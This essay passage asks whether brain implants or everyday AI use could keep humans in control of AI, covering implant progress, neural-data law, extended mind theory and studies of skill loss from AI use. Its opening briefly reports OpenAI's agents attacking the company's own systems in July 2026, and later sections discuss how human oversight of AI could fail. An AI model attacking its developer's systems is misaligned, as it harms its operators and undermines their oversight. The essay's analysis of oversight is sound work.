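Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. This doesn't always take much bandwidth. An order to stop takes only one bit, though the person has to know when to give it. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company's own systems in July 2026, responders began to stop the test runs five and a half hours after the first alert. Faster typing would have saved almost none of that time. An overseer merged with an AI would also face the same competition as an ordinary one, because a rival could gain speed by removing the human.

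The link also gives power to whoever makes it. In 2017 Altman complained that "our phones control us", and that algorithms optimise for what their creators want in ways no human could figure out. An implant is harder to stop using than a phone. Sebastian, a medical student in the British trial, uses his implant for up to 17 hours a day.

In UOC's *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, the legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz gives an example that he considers already technically feasible. A company monitors your brain activity while you play a game and tests how you react to, say, red cars. It may find desires that you don't fully understand yourself and use them for advertising. If Kozai is right about stimulation, no company can currently write an opinion into a brain. But a company could still influence people by reading their reactions and choosing what to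 show them. However, some governments have begun to protect neural data by law.

This matters especially for the oversight of AI, because Musk and Altman have each founded an implant company and also run one of the AI developers that people would supervise. An inspector who used a Neuralink device to examine Musk's AI models, or a Merge Labs device to examine OpenAI's, would depend on software from a company linked to the one under inspection. A bank regulator who worked on a computer supplied by the bank would have a similar problem.

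In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Torres (2026) expects the technology elite to keep the merger for themselves, just as they already separate themselves with gated communities and private bunkers, while everyone else becomes obsolete and therefore disposable. Torres also argues that the aim is to replace humanity rather than improve its condition, and that everyday AI, such as chatbots that write term papers or act as companions, gets people used to being replaced.

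Unequal access to implants is a legitimate concern. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) lists inequality, privacy and autonomy among the problems of implants for healthy people. Sacra puts the total cost of a Neuralink implant at about $40,000, and even a generous company could not operate on everyone. If implants did keep people in charge of AI, only a few thousand people would have that control at first.

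Much of the rest of Torres's case is about uploading, which means copying a mind onto a computer. Altman has said he would love that, but it has little to do with a device that reads signals for moving a hand. Altman describes the best case as a team whose members care about everyone. We may doubt that he can bring this about, but Torres is wrong to claim that, by Altman's own account, most of us will be enslaved and eliminated even in the best case.

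### Whether implants would come in time

Neuralink is behind its own schedule. In 2023 it showed investors a plan for 38 implants by the end of 2025, but it had done 19 by then, according to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a tally kept by fans. The plan called for another 79 in 2026 and 499 in 2027. Musk has announced high-volume production and fully automated surgery for 2026. In The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push*, the head of a competitor, INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, takes "high-volume" to mean hundreds of implants a year, rising toward the low thousands.

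Performance has grown slowly too. The best cursor rates rose from 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to a little over 10 in January 2026, doubling about every six years. This doubling time is a rough estimate because only a few patients took part and the tests may not be exactly comparable. The time horizons of AI models have been doubling every four to seven months.

Implants for healthy people would presumably take longer still. Regulators weigh the danger of brain surgery against its benefits, and someone who can't move has much more to gain from controlling a cursor with an implant than someone who can use their hands. Kurzweil expects AI to reach human-level intelligence by 2029, but he doesn't expect people to begin merging with machines until around 2045. For about sixteen years, people would have to manage AI at or above their own level without the merger that is supposed to help them follow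 it.

In support of merging, Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* says it is hard to imagine how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without new technologies, including a faster fusion of humans and machines. That may be true, but needing fusion doesn't mean we can build it in time.

A more specific reply is that brain interfaces could make AI safer before they enhance anyone. Pugnet wants AI to learn human values and intentions from brain signals instead of inferring them from what people write. Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology and co-founder of an interface company, works on headsets that read a person's mental state without surgery or any effort by the wearer. Developers now rely on people to rate an AI's answers, but could train it on these signals instead. In Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s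 how*, Zander calls this "the only promising technology that could really solve the alignment problem".

This proposal avoids the objections about surgery and bandwidth because it requires reactions from many people, and those reactions don't need to be fast. But while a headset might detect a reviewer's unease about an answer, she won't feel uneasy about an error she hasn't noticed. As AI takes on work that fewer people can follow, reviewers' reactions become a poorer guide to whether the work is right, just as their ratings do.

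If outside control can hold for a few years, as Pugnet thinks, another possible reply is that developers could slow AI down until the implants are ready. Merging would then depend on slowing AI and could not replace it. Advocates of merging who think nobody can slow AI have to hope that brain surgery will improve faster than software, and Neuralink's record so far gives them little reason to expect that.

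## Rules for brain devices and neural data

Brain implants are developing slowly enough for governments to write rules before anyone sells one to healthy people. In October 2026 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a report by RAND Europe on how to govern interfaces that take people beyond normal human abilities. Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026) notes that some harms already exist even though the rules have come early. Companies already sell headsets that record brain activity, and some patients have implants made by companies that have since gone out of business.

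### How RAND separates augmentation from treatment

RAND's researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed technical and legal experts, and used hypothetical scenarios to test existing law. According to Nexithon Technologies, they held nine structured interviews and took seven scenarios to a workshop in Brussels in June. They distinguish augmentation from treatment, rehabilitation and optimisation. Augmentation raises a physical, cognitive, emotional or moral capacity beyond what is typical or average for humans. Optimisation presumably means raising a person's capacities as far as possible within the normal range.

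Suppose an implant steadies the hand of a neurosurgeon recovering from a stroke. If it only restores the steadiness she had before, it counts as rehabilitation. If a software update makes her hand steadier than any other surgeon's, the same implant counts as augmentation. The baseline is also unclear. Her hand was probably steadier than most people's before the stroke, so even full recovery would take her beyond the typical range.

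RAND's main finding is that the difficulties depend mostly on how and where people use a device, what expectations it creates, and who gets the risk, control and opportunity. Whether the device qualifies as augmentation matters much less. The first of RAND's nine recommendations is therefore to regulate by use case, "not just by technology".

Four more recommendations protect the user: a right to refuse, protection of neural data, reversibility (so that people can stop using a device and go back), and lifecycle accountability (so that someone remains responsible for the device throughout its life). The remaining four are to address equity early, coordinate regulators nationally and internationally, monitor the technology, and consider social acceptability.

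Regulating brain devices by use could run into the problem that the first draft of the EU's AI Act had with ChatGPT, which was hard to classify because it has many uses. An implant that controls a cursor can operate any program, so it may be just as hard to classify. EU Policy Lab (2025) asks whether regulating by use makes sense at all when the line between medical and non-medical can blur. Regulation by use could also be combined with regulation of the device itself, with one set of rules for the device's safety and another for what an employer or a school may do with it.

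### A headset at work

Suppose a software company in Berlin offers its staff a headset that reads electrical activity through the scalp and estimates how well the wearer is concentrating. Her AI assistant uses the estimate to decide when to interrupt her and how much to explain. Wearing it is voluntary, and staff who do so finish a fifth more work. (No product has reliably achieved this, but the headset needs no surgery, so a company could offer one sooner than an implant.)

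An employer that wants to collect neural data from its staff would probably need a legal ground other than consent. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent is valid only if the person gives it freely, and European data protection authorities doubt that employees can do so when their employer is asking. Mondaq's *Beyond Special Category Data* describes how 20 members of the British public discussed such cases over three sessions in March 2026 for the UK's data protection regulator. They supported devices that track driver fatigue but strongly opposed monitoring employees' focus. They also thought the imbalance of power at work would make it hard for employees to opt out meaningfully. The group was too small to represent the British public, but its view of consent is close to that of the European authorities.

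The same regulation gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, such as health data. Brain data isn't on the list, so it gets this protection only if it also falls into a listed category. A record showing signs of epilepsy would qualify as health data, but a concentration score might not. The British jurors wanted a new legal category for brain data partly for this reason.

The AI Act also bans AI that infers workers' emotions from data about their bodies, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawyers could dispute whether concentration is an emotion. If the company used the scores to evaluate staff, the system would probably count as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027. Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *The EU's AI Act could indirectly regulate emerging neurotechnologies* (2026) notes that the EU did not design the Act for such devices.

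Discrimination law covers only some objections to brain devices at work. EU law prohibits employers from disadvantaging staff because of disability, age, religion or ethnic origin, among other grounds. EU Policy Lab points out that hair thickness and skin tone can change a device's readings. If a headset worked badly for some ethnic groups and a company promoted the people with the best scores, members of those groups who were passed over might have a good discrimination case. But a programmer who doesn't want her employer to record her brain activity would usually have no case, because that objection isn't a protected characteristic.

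The law is weakest at the end of the device's life. If the programmer leaves for another company, it's unclear who owns the neural data she produced at work, a question EU Policy Lab also raises. Her employer might delete the recordings but keep an AI model trained on them. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, she loses a tool she has learned to rely on. This could be much worse for someone with an implant. In *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology*, Curtis recalls a 2022 *Nature* report about patients left without support for their implants when companies closed or stopped providing it. EU medical-device law makes manufacturers monitor their products after sale, but it can't make a bankrupt company repair them, and it generally doesn't cover a non-medical headset that only reads brain activity. In the United States, *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), by Congress's auditor,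 GAO, also lists data ownership and long-term support for implants as unresolved.

RAND finds that no single regime is sufficient and that health, data protection, consumer, employment, equality and defence authorities will have to coordinate. It names three problems that don't fit neatly into any existing framework: coercion in competitive settings, the governance of neural data, and accountability over a device's lifecycle. All three arise in the Berlin office, even though each law works largely as lawmakers intended.

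In slides for a March 2026 hearing of the German Ethics Council, Laura Bernáez Timón, a researcher at the Centre for Future Generations, proposes translating existing laws into guidance for the industry, with model consent forms and stricter rules on marketing claims (Bernáez Timón, 2026). These measures would help a company that wants to comply, but would do less for the programmer who refuses.

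### What the special rules bind

Several governments have adopted or proposed rules specifically for brain devices and neural data, but few of these rules would bind the company if it moved its office out of Berlin.

| Rule | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | Adopted November 2025 | Nobody legally; it guides member states |
| Chile's constitutional amendment | In force since 2021 | The state, and companies through the courts |
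| Colorado's neural-data law | In force since August 2024 | Companies that handle consumers' data, but not data about their own staff |
| California's neural-data law | In force since January 2025 | Larger companies, including as employers |
| US MIND Act | Bill in committee as of mid-2026 | Federal agencies, if it passes |

UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, has the most detailed rules for workplaces. Its 194 member states adopted them by acclamation, but Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that they are not legally binding. According to a summary by three national commissions for UNESCO, employers must consult workers and decide jointly with them before using any brain device, and workers must opt in and be able to opt out at any time. Employers may not collect neural data outside working hours. States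 should also ensure that their enhancement policies do not worsen inequality. The United States, where Neuralink and Merge Labs are based, has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

Chile's 2021 amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. (*Neural privacy*, by Moens, wrongly gives the date as 2012.) The Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case between the American company Emotiv and Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment. Girardi had bought an Emotiv headset. The company stored his brain data on its servers, and he couldn't export his recordings with a free account. The court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to check whether the device complied with Chilean rules. It held that the company needed specific consent to use his data for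 research, even after removing his name. The ruling shows that a court can enforce such a right against a foreign company, but it formally binds only the parties, and few customers know the law as well as Girardi did.

U.S. state laws define neural data differently. The Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes AI-written news, reports that Colorado protects neural data only when a company uses it to identify someone, while California includes signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Colorado's privacy law also excludes people acting as employees, and either limit would exclude the headset. California's law does cover employees. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cantwell, Schumer, Markey Introduce Legislation to Shield Americans' Brain Data* says these two states, along with Montana and Connecticut, require clear consent. This overstates California's law, which mostly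 lets people restrict certain uses of their data and doesn't make companies ask first.

California also excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. If the company replaced the headset with a camera and inferred concentration from eye movements, the neural-data rule would no longer apply, even though the programmer would be revealing much the same thing. UNESCO's rules cover both kinds of data. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, wants regulators to look beyond individual devices and the privacy of neural data, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026).

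The United States has no federal law on neural data, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Senators Propose "MIND Act" to Study and Recommend National Standards* (2025) explains. In September 2025, three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act, which would mainly order a study. The bill, published as the U.S. Congress' *Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act of 2025* (2025), would give the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, a year and $10 million to propose a framework. The commission would study headsets and indirect signals such as eye tracking, and consider whether some uses should be banned even when people consent.

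The bill's only binding limits apply to what federal agencies buy and operate. After the FTC's report, the White House science office would have 180 days to write guidance, the budget office another 60 to make it binding, and agencies a further year before the prohibition took effect. If everyone used the full time, that would be about two years and eight months after enactment. PolicySoup's *MIND Act of 2025* shows the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

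### What it costs to refuse

The Berlin company could follow UNESCO's opt-in rule and still leave its staff with little choice. Suppose two programmers, Ana and Ben, compete for a promotion that each values at 100 points. Each counts the discomfort and lost privacy of wearing the headset as a loss of 20 points. If both or neither wear it, each has a 50% chance of promotion. If only one wears it, that person's chance is 90%.

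If both refuse the headset, each can expect 50 points. If Ana alone wears it, she can expect 70 (90 minus 20) and Ben 10. If both wear it, each can expect 30. Whatever Ben does, Ana does better by wearing it, since 70 beats 50 and 30 beats 10. The same is true for Ben. Both therefore choose to wear it, and each can expect 30 points instead of 50.

A right to refuse doesn't change this result, because Ana and Ben already have one. They need a way to lose less by refusing, or to refuse together. The company could promise to ignore the headset in promotions, but it would struggle to tell how much of Ana's work was due to the headset. UNESCO's requirement that employers decide jointly with workers is more promising, since staff voting together would compare 50 with 30. But the vote wouldn't bind a rival company, and if the rival's staff finish a fifth more work, Ana's employer may start to lose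 customers.

Arab48's *سباق رقاقات الدماغ يثير مخاوف على خصوصية البشر ومستقبلهم* (2026), drawing on a Politico report, quotes the investor D. Scott Phoenix as predicting that people will reject brain chips at first but later accept them for the competitive abilities they bring. He compares this to smartphones.

A fair objection to a right to refuse these devices is that nobody has a general right to refuse a computer at work, and few people want such a right. If the headset made the company richer and it paid Ana and Ben 30 points each in bonuses, they would have 60 points each with the headset and 50 without it. Competition would then have left them both better off. But an implant carries surgical risks, may be hard to reverse, and stays with the employee after work. The case for a strong right to refuse therefore seems much better for implants than for a headset that Ana can leave on her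 desk.

States face a similar problem, but they have no employer to appeal to. The Belfer Center's *Augmentation Nation* warns that China and Russia are accelerating human augmentation with "ethically permissive approaches", and that the United States could lose its lead because its efforts are fragmented. Strategists in Beijing could use the same argument about the Americans. GCSP's *The Brain as a Battlefield* (2026) adds that armed forces can repurpose civilian devices, so even a medical advance may worry a rival. In the spring of 2026 China became the first country to approve an invasive brain-computer interface, according to Bioteknologirådet (2026), Norway's biotechnology advisory board. That system isn't evidence of a military programme, but a government that fears such a programme may respond anyway. Soldiers would also find it harder than Ana to refuse, because they can't easily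 resign.

### Do we need neurorights?

Campaigners have proposed "neurorights", new human rights that would protect the brain and mind, including a right to mental privacy. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz thinks they are a mistake and that governments should strengthen existing rights instead. He tells UOC that freedom of thought and mental integrity are already human rights, and that calling for new rights implies the existing ones are insufficient.

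India offers some support for his view. Moens reports that Indian police have used a brain-wave test called BEOS for two decades to judge whether suspects took part in a crime. The test has scant scientific basis, and a government committee called it "sub-optimal" in 2008. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that police could not impose such tests on anyone, based on the ordinary rights to personal liberty and against self-incrimination. Police may still test suspects who agree. A suspect in custody may well agree because refusing looks like guilt. A new right to mental privacy would have the same problem if people could waive it.

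Szoszkiewicz and Yuste reply that mental privacy raises problems beyond those of traditional data protection. The British jurors gave one plausible reason: brain data can capture subconscious thoughts and intentions that people can't fully control. People who put on a headset don't know what they are disclosing, as they would when filling in a form, and later software may find more in the same recording. Existing rules also haven't stopped companies from claiming broad permission to use brain data. Moens cites a Neurorights Foundation review of 30 consumer companies' privacy policies, most of which set no limits on that use.

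This is a good argument for stricter rules on data, but it doesn't show that the brain needs a separate right. Eye movements and heart rate can also reveal things we don't mean to disclose. Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) warns of a significant gap between companies' claims about their devices and what the devices can do, and says the belief that these devices can read minds is a widespread misconception. A right designed to protect against mind-reading could miss the cruder measurements that employers are more likely to use.

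Girardi's case fits both views. The court cited the new amendment but also relied on existing Chilean law about personal data and research on humans, so he might have won without the amendment. Still, the amendment made it easier to argue that his brain data deserved special care. Bublitz himself notes that human rights law doesn't bind companies directly and that governments have to protect people from them. Whichever right the programmer in Berlin relied on, she would still need a labour law limiting what her employer could ask of her or reward.

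## People who think with AI every day

The programmer in Berlin can leave her headset on the desk, but she may struggle to do her job without her AI assistant. If the assistant reads only what she types, the rules for brain devices don't cover it. Some people would still say she has begun to merge with it, even without surgery. Two philosophers argued long before ChatGPT that something outside the skull can be part of a person's mind.

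### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) starts with the video game Tetris, where players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape in your head takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. If we would count the implant's work as thinking, they see no good reason not to count using the button as thinking too. They argue that we can't rule out the button just because it is outside the skull, since whether that matters is the point in dispute.

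Clark and Chalmers argue that even beliefs can exist outside the head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there instead, even though his brain would have been the same.

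Clark and Chalmers don't think every handy source of information counts as part of the mind. Otto's notebook does because he rarely acts without consulting it, can easily get at the information, automatically accepts what he finds, and consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They concede that this past acceptance may not be necessary, since people might pick up beliefs without noticing. In 1998 they expected the internet to fail several of these tests unless the user was "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", a description that now fits a lot of people.

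### Does an AI assistant qualify?

The office worker who opens a chatbot before writing any difficult letter uses it constantly for that task. She can also reach it easily, unless the provider has an outage or withdraws the model she is used to. Clark and Chalmers allow for short interruptions, since Otto can't read his notebook in the shower and Inga has to sleep.

Automatic acceptance is a more awkward criterion. If she argues with the chatbot and throws away half of what it writes, it counts less clearly as part of her mind than if she pasted everything in unread. By this test, a tool joins the mind most fully when the user stops checking it, a habit that a supervisor would call automation bias. Anyone who hopes that fusion will keep people in control of AI should find this uncomfortable. The problem is smaller for Otto, who can safely trust his notebook because he wrote it.

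The chatbot fails the test of past acceptance because it gives her sentences she has never seen before. It is more like another person. Clark and Chalmers think other people could in principle hold some of our beliefs for us, such as a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals. But a waiter who recommended something new every evening would be giving advice, and the customer could hardly claim to have believed it all along.

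The philosopher Brie Gertler separates Clark and Chalmers's claim about processing from their more contentious claim about beliefs. A chatbot that reorders the office worker's paragraphs does something similar to the Tetris button, so it may well be part of her thinking. But an argument it invents is not her belief until she has understood and accepted it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a separate category for such cases, somewhere between creating what one intended and extending one's thinking into a tool. The letter fits this category quite well, because she meant to write it but didn't have the chatbot's arguments in mind when she began.

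Other philosophers reject this idea. As *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, defenders of "embedded" cognition agree that we rely heavily on our surroundings but deny that any part of them is literally part of the mind. The disagreement often makes no practical difference, because the office worker loses the same ability if the service closes. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* describes another tradition, distributed cognition, which studies how people and tools divide a task rather than where one mind ends. That approach is probably more useful for understanding control, since we want to know who set the goal and who checked the answer.

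The boundary between a mind and its tools matters morally. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a provider that replaces a model overnight may be interfering with its users' minds. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* warns that people are extending their minds into devices that others own, monitor and partly manipulate for their own material interests. The notebook in Clark and Chalmers's example is different because only its owner, Otto, has an interest in what it says.

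Clark later added that the human organism remains the core of extended thinking and "currently the most active element". *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this and suggests that machines might extend their thinking into us. An AI agent that works for eight hours and interrupts a person twice, once for a password and once for a missing fact, comes close to doing this.

### What pupils could do after losing the tool

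People often read more into studies of AI and thinking than the studies show, because they confuse three effects. Using AI may improve someone's work while they have it, leave them less able to do that work without it (or keep them from ever learning how), or change their opinions. Any of these can happen without the others.

The clearest evidence that AI can help people with a task without helping them learn is a field experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group of pupils practised with only their textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT.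 A third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same kind of model but included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*.

During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the group without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. The researchers then took the tools away and tested everyone. Pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI, while pupils who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had never had it. If the pupils without AI had scored 40 out of 100 both times, the results would have looked like this:

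| Group | Practice, with the tool | Test, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 40 |
| GPT Base | 59 | 33 |
| GPT Tutor | 91 | about 40 |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both tools were excellent. GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but its huge advantage in practice didn't lead to better test results. The experiment gave pupils only six hours of practice, in one subject at one school, so it doesn't show what happens after years of use or whether the pupils later caught up.

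*PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, cites a much longer study, covering 3.2 million student interactions with teaching software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent far less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions about the same material. The study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so other changes over the decade may explain part of the decline. But the Turkish experiment has different weaknesses and found an effect in the same direction, which makes both results more believable.

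Adults learning something new seem to have a similar problem. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people learned about a topic with either Google or an AI, then wrote advice to a friend without help. The AI users spent less time learning and learned less. Their advice was shorter and less distinctive, and readers found it less helpful. The Google users had to open links and combine what they found, whereas the AI did that for its users.

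### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The pupils failed to acquire a skill. The evidence that people who use AI lose skills they already have is weaker. Cash and colleagues report a study by Budzyń and others of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4 per cent of patients. Over the next three months, they had the tool for some patients and not for others. They found adenomas in only 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it, or about 60 fewer per 1,000 patients.

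A drop this large would matter a great deal, but the study was observational and compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between them. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may still have had the skill but looked less carefully because they were used to the machine's help. That would be just as bad for the patients, though presumably easier to fix. A study in which doctors worked without the tool for a few weeks could help distinguish the two explanations, since attention should recover faster than lost skill.

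Cash and colleagues think that offloading a skill completely will probably weaken it, but they are less worried about basic abilities such as attention and working memory. In decades of research on brain training, people have improved at the exercises they practise and at little else. If practice barely improves these basic abilities, disuse may not weaken them much either. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because schooling does seem to raise basic abilities modestly, and nobody has yet followed people who have used AI since early childhood.

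### Essay writers who couldn't quote their essays

The best-known study in this field is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, from the MIT Media Lab. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people from universities around Boston write essays on questions from American college entrance tests. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could search the web without AI answers, and a third had no tools. Each person stayed in the same group for three essays and wore a headset that recorded brain activity. Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the people who had worked without tools used ChatGPT.

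The researchers reported that connections between brain regions were weakest in the ChatGPT group and strongest in the group without tools. After the first session, 83 per cent of ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 11 per cent in each of the other groups, according to PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing*. By the third session, only six of the 18 ChatGPT users could not quote correctly (Science Chronicle, 2025). In the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connections when they wrote unaided. Kosmyna and colleagues called this effect "cognitive debt".

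These results are weak evidence. In their comment on the essay study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that such a design needs about 159 participants. They also point out that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they chose them, and that with so many tests, some connections will look significant by chance. The essay study also contradicts itself about the fourth session. In one place, the former ChatGPT users quote their essays better than the people who had just switched to ChatGPT, and in another they quote them worse.

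Stanković and colleagues also argue that people who searched the web were as good at quoting as people without tools, which counts against the idea that more delegation means more debt. This is a good objection to a general theory of tools, but it doesn't do much to defend chatbots, since their users were the ones who struggled to quote.

The quoting result is large, but it has a dull explanation. People find it hard to quote text that they didn't compose. It shows that ChatGPT users did less of the writing, which is hardly surprising, and not that they had become worse at remembering or arguing. The study also lasted four months only because of scheduling. Each person wrote three essays in that time, or four at most, so it says very little about daily use. On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers themselves called the findings preliminary and noted that the paper had not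 been through peer review as of June 2025. Other scientists gave similar warnings in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*

ChatGPT users said they felt little ownership of their essays. This finding counts against deep fusion, because it suggests they could still tell, at least a few minutes later, that much of the work wasn't theirs. Cash and colleagues list as an open question whether people will come to mistake an AI's ideas for their own.

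### Whose opinions?

A person can keep all her skills and still take her opinions from an AI. This isn't always bad, since changing her mind is an improvement when the AI is right. The danger is that she changes her mind because the answer sounds fluent and confident, and would have done so even if it were wrong.

The research on this is more scattered. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* cites an experiment in which people who searched by chatting with an AI asked more one-sided questions than people who used ordinary search. They became even more one-sided when the AI agreed with their views. *PAUSE* describes how novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than others and often copied details from its pictures. It also describes AI-drafted email replies that were more uniformly positive than people's own.

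These experiments measured what people looked up, drew and sent. A worker who sends a cheerful AI-written reply may be as annoyed with her colleague as before. To show that AI changes convictions, researchers would have to ask people what they believe before and after talking to it, and again some months later.

There is better evidence that people accept AI output they don't understand. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites an analysis of 621 student diaries that identified "black-box code acceptance", in which students use code without knowing how it works. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), which draws on a survey of science and engineering students, found that neither seniority nor experience with AI automatically made students more careful. It suggests that students may delegate work, get worse at it, and so delegate even more. The survey can't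 show that this happens, because it doesn't follow the same students as their skills change.

### The calculator reply

People have worried about tools that do our thinking since at least Socrates, as New Scientist points out, and they have usually been too pessimistic. Most of us are worse at long division than our grandparents were, but this hardly matters because calculators do it better and we now work on harder problems. Someone who forgets how to write a first draft may similarly have lost nothing she needs.

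This is a serious reply, and the resilience of basic abilities supports it. But a calculator is nearly always right, so its user rarely needs the skill she has lost, and a rough check often catches an error. If the screen shows 3,990 for 19 times 21, she can see that the answer should be near 20 times 20, or 400, and that she has mistyped something. An AI's summary of a medical study, however, may contain a mistake that she could find only by reading the study and applying some statistics, which are the skills she stops practising when she lets AI read studies for her.

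A calculator also leaves her to decide what to calculate and why. An AI assistant can make those decisions too, so it's less clear what harder problems she would move on to. The reply is strongest for tasks where AI is reliable and mistakes are easy to see, and it gets weaker as people hand over their judgement.

### Can people oversee what they can't judge?

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) makes the worry about control more exact with an economic model. Each person has some cognitive capital, the ability to reason and check things without AI. Cognitive debt is the stock of work a person has produced with AI but could not reproduce, verify or correct alone. In each period, people choose what fraction of the hard steps to hand over to AI, from 0 to 1, and how much to practise unaided, which reduces the debt. Using AI purely as a tutor or checker counts as 0 if people still have to do the reasoning.

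By this definition, someone can be deep in debt and still do excellent work, as long as the AI is right. But suppose a woman asks an AI 1,000 questions a year. It gets 50 wrong and she spots 30 of them, so 20 wrong answers mislead her. A few years later, a better model gets only 30 wrong, but she is out of practice and spots only 9. Now 21 wrong answers mislead her, one more than before, even though the AI is much more accurate.

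The same thing can happen to a group. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* notes that "cognitive debt" can refer to a team's fading shared understanding of its own software. An AI company whose models write most of its code could gradually lose this understanding, even if each engineer remained as clever as before.

A population that can't judge AI output unaided may still be able to oversee AI. Few passengers can inspect a jet engine, but flying is still very safe because inspectors check the engines for them. Most people don't need to check an AI's mathematics if enough independent specialists can do it and the public can identify them. People can also use one AI to check another, which helps if the two don't make the same mistakes.

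But today's inspectors learned their skills before they had AI, and the Turkish experiment suggests that their successors may learn less if they practise with a tool that gives them the answers. This seems to me a bigger threat than existing experts losing their skills, and it would take longer to notice, because a shortage of good inspectors would appear only when today's inspectors retired.

Citizens also have to make some judgements for themselves, including whether to support limits on AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether OpenAI should slow down is consulting OpenAI's own product. The answer may be fair, but she needs some knowledge of her own to tell whether it is.

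Many experts expect people to hand over many decisions to AI. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 386 of them, and 82 per cent said that AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life and in society's main systems within ten years. Asked about the time when AI is significantly more advanced, 56 per cent thought it would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. That wording is too broad, since it covers both a map that suggests a route and a program that refuses a loan. Forty-five per cent expected people to be only a little resilient to the change, or not at all, and only 33 per cent expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction with AI. Loss of human agency worried the experts most. These are opinions from people who chose to answer, so they are better evidence of what worries experts than of what will happen.

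Some of these experts want developers to build stopping points into AI where users have to reflect before they go on. The results with GPT Tutor suggest that such changes can work. Cash and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who use AI for feedback on their own work, or study its writing as an example, do better later even without it. So whether using AI does harm depends a good deal on whether people still do the part they need to learn.

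A school can choose GPT Tutor for its pupils and keep GPT Base out of the classroom, but it can't keep GPT Base off their phones. Adults choose for themselves, usually with a deadline. An office worker who wants to finish a letter by five may not welcome a chatbot that asks for her thoughts before writing it. A company that added such questions could lose her to a competitor whose chatbot just writes the letter.

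## Human reviewers of machine-made work, and gradual disempowerment

An office worker who has a chatbot draft a letter has only that letter to read before she sends it. But when AI writes most of a company's software, reviewers have far more to review than they used to, and their managers have reasons not to wait for them to finish.

### Reviewing code at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

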